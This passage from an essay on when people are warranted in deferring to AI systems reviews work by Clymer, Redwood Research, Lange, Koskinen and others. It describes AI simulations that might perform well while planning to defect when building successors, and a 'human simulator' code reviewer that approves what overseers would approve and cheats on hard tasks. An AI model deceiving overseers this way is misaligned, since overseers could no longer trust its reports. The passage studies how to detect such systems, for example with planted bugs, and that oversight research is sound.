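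*How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a 2025 post by Joshua Clymer, offers a more hopeful proposal, in which developers create a varied population of AI simulations of a human researcher. These would tend to go wrong in different ways and could notice and repair one another's failures. However, a simulation might carry out six-month tasks safely while planning to defect once it has the job of creating its successor. People could not detect this from a perfect record on six-month tasks, just as they could not tell from the code reviewer's record what it would do with subtle bugs. According to the post, such a thought might be detectable, and catching this kind of pretence is at least easier than coping with a massive change in the conditions under which the systems work. That may be right, but trust would then depend on the detection method rather than the record, and people would have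 to test that method on systems they already know to be pretending.

A less drastic option is to defer to AI systems on only some tasks. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* predicts that this will become important well before anyone defers to them completely. Partial deference also seems to fit the evidence people can get much better, because a system's record on one kind of task supports deference on that kind and very little else.

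### Deferring to an epistemic authority

People already defer to doctors and lawyers whose reasoning they can't assess. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks when they should also defer to an AI system. He uses the philosopher Christoph Jäger's account of *epistemic authority*. Roughly, a source is an epistemic authority for someone if she correctly recognises that it is much better placed than she is in some field, and that it is able and willing to help her reach the truth there. Lange thinks some AI systems could qualify even if they have no beliefs.

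*Preemptionism* is the view that a person should let an authority's judgement replace her own reasons instead of adding it to them. Linda Zagzebski defends it for human authorities. The argument for it is that deferring usually makes a person more accurate. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 95 per cent of the time, a doctor is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases they will disagree about 23 times, and the system will be right in about 19 of those. If the doctor sometimes follows her own judgement when they disagree, she will usually be less accurate than if she always deferred, unless she can pick out the 4 or so cases in which the system is wrong.

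Lange rejects preemptionism for AI systems. An impressive record may lead people to assume that a system has already considered everything they know, and an opaque system gives few signs of when it is out of its depth. A doctor who drops her own reasons in favour of an unexplained verdict is also left with no reasons at all. He prefers a *total evidence* view, on which the system's output counts as one strong reason among others. A user should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider her deference in four circumstances:

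1. The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
4. The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

This is sensible advice for a hospital with a well-tested scanner. It is closer to preemptionism than Lange suggests, because a user who finds that none of the four conditions applies defers. It also gives little support for accepting the outputs of systems that surpass their overseers. If people can validate a system only on questions they can check, the questions they can't check lie outside its validated field, and under the first condition they should withhold deference. To avoid that conclusion, they would have to count success on easier questions as validation for harder ones, an inference that the human simulator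 undermines. The fourth condition is also hard to apply, because someone who can't follow a system's reasoning often can't say what it left out. Lange himself thinks that few current systems meet his requirements.

Other writers want systems to help users judge each answer. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that relying on an output is warranted only if the system makes its limits clear, lets users inspect and contest the basis of its claims, and treats them as people whose own knowledge counts. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, ask for demonstrable competence, claims that people can test, and intellectually virtuous behaviour. A system that met these standards would be easier to use well, but a user can contest only what she understands, and a human simulator would be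 very good at offering explanations that satisfy her. These features therefore help most when the user could have judged the answer without them, given enough time.

### Relying on something that nobody answers for

Deference to human experts depends on more than their accuracy. Koskinen's *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2023) starts from the fact that scientists have to use work by colleagues that they can't check themselves. Many philosophers hold that this is acceptable only because scientists *trust* their colleagues, in a sense that goes beyond *relying* on them. Trust in this sense can be betrayed, whereas a thermometer can only disappoint the people who rely on it. Scientists trust colleagues to be honest and careful, and they control that trust through training, peer review and records that let others recheck the work if doubts arise.

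Scientific instruments fit this account as long as some trustworthy person understands how each one works and takes responsibility for it. According to Koskinen, opaque AI systems don't fit, because scientists depend on them without being able to see how they reach their results, and the systems can't take responsibility for anything. Nor does anyone understand them well enough to vouch for them as a physicist vouches for her detector. Koskinen considers several replies, including that a person and an AI system form one extended agent for which the person is responsible, and finds that each conflicts with the view that science depends on trust between responsible people.

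One could answer that responsibility doesn't require understanding every step. The people who test a diagnostic network can be honest or dishonest about the tests, and others can hold them to account for what they report. Doctors then trust the testers and rely on the network. That answer seems adequate when good tests exist, but in the cases that matter here they don't, so the testers could vouch only for the system's record on easier questions. Koskinen's objection is therefore most serious for the most capable systems. Her point is that science's ordinary way of making dependence reasonable no longer works for them, so reliability would have to be the only justification for depending on them. This does not show that their outputs are false, or even unreliable.

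### What each theory of warrant would ask for

Suppose two laboratories use AI systems to review code. Both systems have perfect records on programs that engineers can judge, but one is an honest reporter and the other a simulator. Each approves a program too complicated for any engineer to assess, and both programs happen to be sound.

For a reliabilist, belief in the first laboratory is justified and belief in the second probably isn't, though nobody in either could tell the difference. Even this verdict depends on how one describes the process. In the earlier example, 700 of the 800 programs that the simulator passed were sound, a success rate of 87.5 per cent, which might be good enough. But the simulator passes nearly all the programs that are too complicated for the engineers, good or bad. If the relevant process is judging those programs, the simulator's approval is no evidence that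 a program is sound. A reliabilist should insist on this narrower description, because people need the system for those programs. She requires the system to be right often enough on questions beyond its overseers' abilities. Computational reliabilists would also ask researchers for reasons to think that it is, and a history of success on easier questions is not enough.

On Burge's view, the default right to believe a source applies only to certain kinds of source, and it is doubtful that a language model is one of them. If the right does apply, the bare possibility that a system is simulating its overseers doesn't remove it, just as the bare possibility of lying doesn't remove the right to believe a stranger. But overseers also know that developers train these systems to produce answers people approve of, and they have seen measured rates of cheating on tasks that are too hard. This gives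 an informed overseer a positive reason for doubt, so she has lost her default warrant. She needs something to answer the doubt about this particular system, such as evidence that it reports bad news its overseers would never have discovered.

An evidentialist would treat the two laboratories alike, because the engineers in both have the same evidence. That evidence does not favour honesty over simulation, so the engineers should suspend judgement about any verdict that depends on the difference. To do better, they need tests on which an honest system and a simulator would give different answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't. A laboratory could have ordinary engineers train the system, then ask much better programmers to plant bugs that those engineers would miss. A simulator of the engineers would approve the buggy code, while an honest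 and capable reviewer would reject it.

If the system caught 50 such bugs, the engineers would have strong evidence that it was not simulating *them*. It might still be simulating the better programmers, whose writings it could have learned from, and no one can plant a bug that is beyond everyone's ability to find. For questions beyond everyone's ability, the evidence would have to come from inspecting the system's internal workings with methods that had already exposed known simulators, or from later events that proved it right where the experts had disagreed. Without either, an evidentialist can still use the output as a lead to investigate or a reason for caution, but she should not yet believe it.
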